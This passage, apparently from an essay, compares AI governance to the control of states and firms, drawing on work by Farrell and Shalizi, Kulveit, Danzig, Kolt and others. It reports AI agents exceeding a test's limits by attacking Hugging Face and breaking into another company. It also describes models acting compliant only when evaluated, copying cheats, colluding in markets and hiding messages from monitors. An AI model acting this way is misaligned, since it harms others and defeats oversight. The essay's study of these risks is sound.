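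Chiang later made the broader claim that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, as quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Someone can accept this and still worry about AI. *My cover story in Jacobin*, a post about an article in the American socialist magazine, criticizes the left for giving up its chance to shape AI by not taking it seriously. One of Alexander's readers connected the two worries, arguing that the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are companies that put money first, so a less ruthless economy would also be safer from AI.

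### Whether large models are only a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that the debate about AI focuses on the wrong thing. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with the thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and with the people who rated its answers. The model condenses their work into a usable form, much as a price condenses what buyers and sellers know.

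In their account, an intelligent agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day, but denied that making models larger would achieve it. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, described language models on his website as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

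That August, Farrell observed that even OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had begun to play down talk of human-level AI (quoted in the blog post *LLMs as cultural technologies*, 2025). In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi repeated that it was a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Farrell and Shalizi criticize Dean Ball, who later drafted most of the Trump administration's plan for AI. Ball had predicted that chief executives would soon have millions of AI agents that follow their orders without question. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than pass orders down. Officials also choose between goals that can't be measured on the same scale, and they notice cases that the rules don't cover. A clerk may understand a rule better after handling an unusual case, while a model is likely to force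 the case into a familiar category.

Subordinates also learn to mislead whoever judges them. Chinese provincial officials whose careers depended on economic growth have doctored their growth figures. If their superiors use a language model to assess them instead, the officials can have their staff write documents designed to get a favorable assessment.

Two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and met most of the standard that Farrell and colleagues had set. The agents learned about their surroundings, acted on what they learned, changed their plans and set themselves new intermediate goals, such as breaking into another company. Their final goal still came from OpenAI's test, so "self-motivated" may be too strong. But someone who thought of the models as a kind of library catalogue would not have predicted any of this behaviour.

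The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or missing in their training data, and nobody had written down a proof before. But they also hoped that models would find connections across human knowledge that no person could see, and the proof might turn out to be one of them.

Farrell and Shalizi are wrong to infer what people can build with a language model from what the model is. They point out that the model itself is not an optimiser, although an optimiser adjusted it during training. But developers now run models in a loop, where each action depends on the result of the last, and train them to finish the task. A company is also a social technology, and on List and Pettit's account it can be an agent. Farrell and Shalizi would reject that example because they deny that bureaucracies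 have intentions. Their position is consistent, and the remaining disagreement is over whether successful prediction is enough to make something an agent.

Their approach is still a good guide to what AI will do inside offices and markets. It also gives good reason to doubt that Ball's army of subordinates would be obedient, since OpenAI's agents did not even stay within the limits of their test.

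### Whether people can govern AI as they governed states and firms

Every earlier social technology did a good deal of harm before people learned to limit it. Farrell and colleagues cite libel law and peer review as limits on the harms of print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators as limits on the harms of markets. They stress that people had to work hard to create these institutions and had to revise them constantly.

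Humanity's survival under states and firms is weaker evidence of their safety than it seems, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it. People have also survived some terrible failures. Farrell and Shalizi recall that officials in Maoist China exaggerated harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

AI also differs from states and firms in ways that affect how well people can control it.

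| | States and firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | They usually act over days or years | They can take thousands of steps before anyone reads the first |
| Copying | They must recruit and train each member | A developer can start another copy in moments |
| Reliance on people | They need workers, soldiers and taxpayers | They need people to supply chips and power, but not to do each task |
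| Refusal and leaks | Any member may disobey or talk | This depends largely on how the developer trained the model |

The speed of AI development matters because regulation tends to follow disaster. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, notes that societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the Wall Street crash. Five years is a long time in AI development; ChatGPT will be less than five years old at the end of 2026. Societies can also learn from a disaster only if it leaves people able to respond.

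Fast systems can have fast safeguards, however. In May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, but an automatic five-second pause in one futures market had helped to stop the fall. People had been able to design that pause in advance because they already knew what a crash looked like.

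A thousand copies of one AI model share its blind spots, so asking another copy for a second opinion may add little, as when thousands of voters follow the same newspaper. But unlike a firm's staff, a model can be tested in a thousand situations before anyone relies on it, and its developer can correct every copy at once.

Rulers have often had to listen to people whose work they needed. Freestone's *The perennial alignment problem* cites Aristotle's remark that the ordinary men who rowed Athens's warships had become indispensable to the city. Those men would not have had this leverage if the ships had not needed rowers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of influence as AI takes over their work.

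Members who speak out have also exposed many abuses. In 2013 current and former Wells Fargo employees told the Los Angeles Times about the bank's sales pressure, and in 2015 the city attorney sued the bank. AI agents can also refuse or report, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face and in Vaid's experiments. But a developer can change how readily every copy of a model refuses, whereas a bank cannot quickly change what its whole staff will object to. A customer who dislikes a model's refusals can also buy a different model.

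### Whether aligning an AI with its developers is enough

Much AI safety research concentrates on the relationship between a powerful AI and its developers. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, which Kulveit wrote with Gavin Leech in 2022, treats this relationship as one of many. The post calls the boundary between any two systems with different goals an "alignment interface". Such boundaries also exist between developers and their employer, and between a company and its government.

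Kulveit and Leech say that researchers usually study one interface and assume the others are separate, or that a well-aligned AI will solve problems such as politics. They expect the problems to affect one another strongly. For example, an AI that was very good at persuasion would change politics even if it did exactly what its developers asked.

They also ask what it means to align an AI with someone who wants conflicting things. In their simple model, a system H has parts p₁, p₂ and so on, each with its own wants, and a rule Σ, such as voting, that combines those wants. An alignment method f takes H and produces an AI, A = f(H). If the parts disagree, several quite different AIs could count as aligned with H.

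For example, an AI serving the court with three judges could award or refuse damages, depending on which of the judges' votes it followed. More worryingly, Kulveit and Leech suggest that an AI may have a reason to push people into agreement, because a united group is easier to serve than a divided one.

Yudkowsky replied that the interface between developers and one AI was "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. A laboratory has to stop its employees from selling its code to a foreign government, but he argued that the skills needed to catch a thief have nothing in common with those needed to build a very intelligent machine that does not kill everyone. He said nobody had a plan for the second task. He thought that putting it next to politics on a diagram encouraged people to work on something easier and believe they were helping. He allowed that good governance might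 leave the world better placed to use a technical miracle, if one occurred.

Kulveit thought the real disagreement was about how suddenly AI would become powerful. He thought Yudkowsky imagined politics going on much as before until a single system killed everyone. Kulveit expected a more gradual change, during which even the strongest AI would be weaker than the rest of the world combined and politics would become very strange. A commenter who had reacted to the post much as Yudkowsky did doubted that this was the real disagreement.

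The events of 2026 fit Kulveit's picture better so far, since hundreds of AI agents attacked a company and the world was able to study the attack afterwards. This does not show that later changes will be as gradual, or that the technical problem is easy. The attack also supports his claim that the problems are linked, because a decision or an oversight inside the company had left the monitors that could have given warning switched off.

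Even if Yudkowsky is right about how hard the technical problem is, solving it might not be enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers can make a powerful AI do what they intend, and a 50% chance that whoever directs it will intend something tolerable. If these are independent, the chance of both is 5%. A complete technical solution would raise that to 50%, while perfect institutions would raise it only to 10%. The technical problem would therefore deserve more attention, but solving it alone would still leave a 50% chance of a bad outcome. If competition makes companies careless, the two chances are not independent, and better institutions would also make it more likely that developers can make the AI do what they intend.

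Yudkowsky also suggested that anyone with a workable technical plan would do best to carry it out and ignore governments. *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State* criticises this way of thinking, which treats companies as the actors and governments as background. The company that wins the race would have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. According to the post, that would mean gaining control of every government on Earth, which governments would have no obvious reason to allow. A government is more likely to try to take control of the company, and whether that would be an improvement depends on the government.

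### What institutions have lent to AI governance

If firms and states will direct AI, it makes sense to ask what people have learned from centuries of controlling them. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, treats markets, bureaucracies and intelligent machines as three kinds of artificial intelligence. Each takes in a simplified version of the world, such as prices or the entries on a form, and looks for patterns in it. Markets reward people for supplying information, bureaucracies order people to supply it, and machines gather what others have left behind.

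Danzig concludes that people should supervise an intelligent machine less like a vehicle and more like a junior official. An army tests a vehicle, approves it and then mostly checks it for wear. A junior official goes through probation, audits and promotion, and gains authority only as their record of good work grows. Danzig also complains that governments spend "tons" on developing AI, "pounds" on training its users and "ounces" on training those who will regulate it.

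This approach assumes that past conduct is a good guide to future conduct. A company that replaces its model every few months in effect has no record by which to judge each new one. A model may also behave differently when someone is watching. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models distinguished tests from real use and appeared compliant only while developers were evaluating them. Human officials also behave differently when they are being evaluated, but their colleagues usually see them on ordinary days as well.

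In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, Micha Elsner (2025) argues that superintelligence would have a precedent in the state, contrary to a common assumption. Elsner thinks the most practical superintelligence would consist of many cooperating systems, and that states already combine different minds to achieve superhuman goals. Political philosophy might therefore help to control such a system. Elsner uses the liberal idea of checks and balances and the philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of legitimacy to explain how the preferences of a state's members constrain what it does.

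The analogy with the state works only if the parts of an AI system have different preferences and can withhold their cooperation, so copies of one model would make poor rival branches of government. A mixture of models from several developers would be better, since Vaid found that some models copied a cheat that another model always reported. Elsner also warns that computers could reduce the number of people who must agree before a state acts, and that competition between states is driving the development of dangerous AI.

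Legal scholars have begun to ask how existing law would apply to AI agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who replaces a start-up's staff with them. One agent collects data from websites and may break their terms of use, so it is subject to the law in practice, even though it is not a legal person. Another might sign a contract for data and sue if the seller fails to deliver. Other agents could draft, interpret and enforce laws.

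Kolt supports "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules and respect the values behind them. This assumes that the law will remain an independent standard. Kolt recognizes this as a weakness, because people did not write existing law with AI agents in mind, and agents that help write and interpret the law will shape the rules that govern them, as a bank would if it drafted its own regulations.

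Applying the law to AI also requires identifying which AI did something. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI speed up the home internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the AIs no longer exist and the rest claim to have followed instructions.

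Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits, and every official act would carry its digital certificate, so that a court could trace the act to the owners. They also expect A-corps to develop coherent goals, because the AIs in charge would avoid sharing money and computing power with AIs that might use them for other goals, and A-corps that chose their subordinates badly would fail.

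The proposal depends on the assumption that AI agents have goals, need resources to pursue them and will avoid conduct that would lose them those resources. Even then, a fine can take no more than an A-corp owns. If an A-corp can gain $100,000 by breaking the law and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $1 million to deter it. If it owns only $300,000, its expected loss is at most $30,000, so breaking the law is still profitable. Human firms pose the same problem, and lawmakers could respond by requiring insurance or minimum capital.

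The argument that badly run A-corps would fail also resembles Alchian's argument about human firms, but badly run human firms fail slowly, and many stay in business. Even if selection worked faster among A-corps, the survivors would not necessarily be those that served their owners or the public. A register of owners would show whom to sue, but not whether that person could still control the company.

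Pierucci and colleagues would leave the agents as they are and change their surroundings. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour once agents interact, because agents may collude even when each follows its instructions. In experiments they cite, AI agents in simulated markets divided the trade among themselves without anyone telling them to. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry a penalty or a reward, and how to record and review the evidence. They aim to make obeying the rules each agent's best choice, as a large enough fine does on Alexander's lake.

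Like Arbel and colleagues, they assume that agents respond to rewards and penalties. Farrell and Shalizi would doubt this, citing research suggesting that language models become a "hot mess" as they reason for longer. Vaid's results partly support each view. Agents copied cheats less often when a reviewer rejected the cheats, but many still copied them. Those agents lost nothing by cheating, so the results do not show how they would respond to a real penalty.

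A governance graph also has to include every route by which agents can act. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents can hide messages in harmless-looking text or prices. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to disguise their messages, because OpenAI had not planned for them to communicate through its software store.
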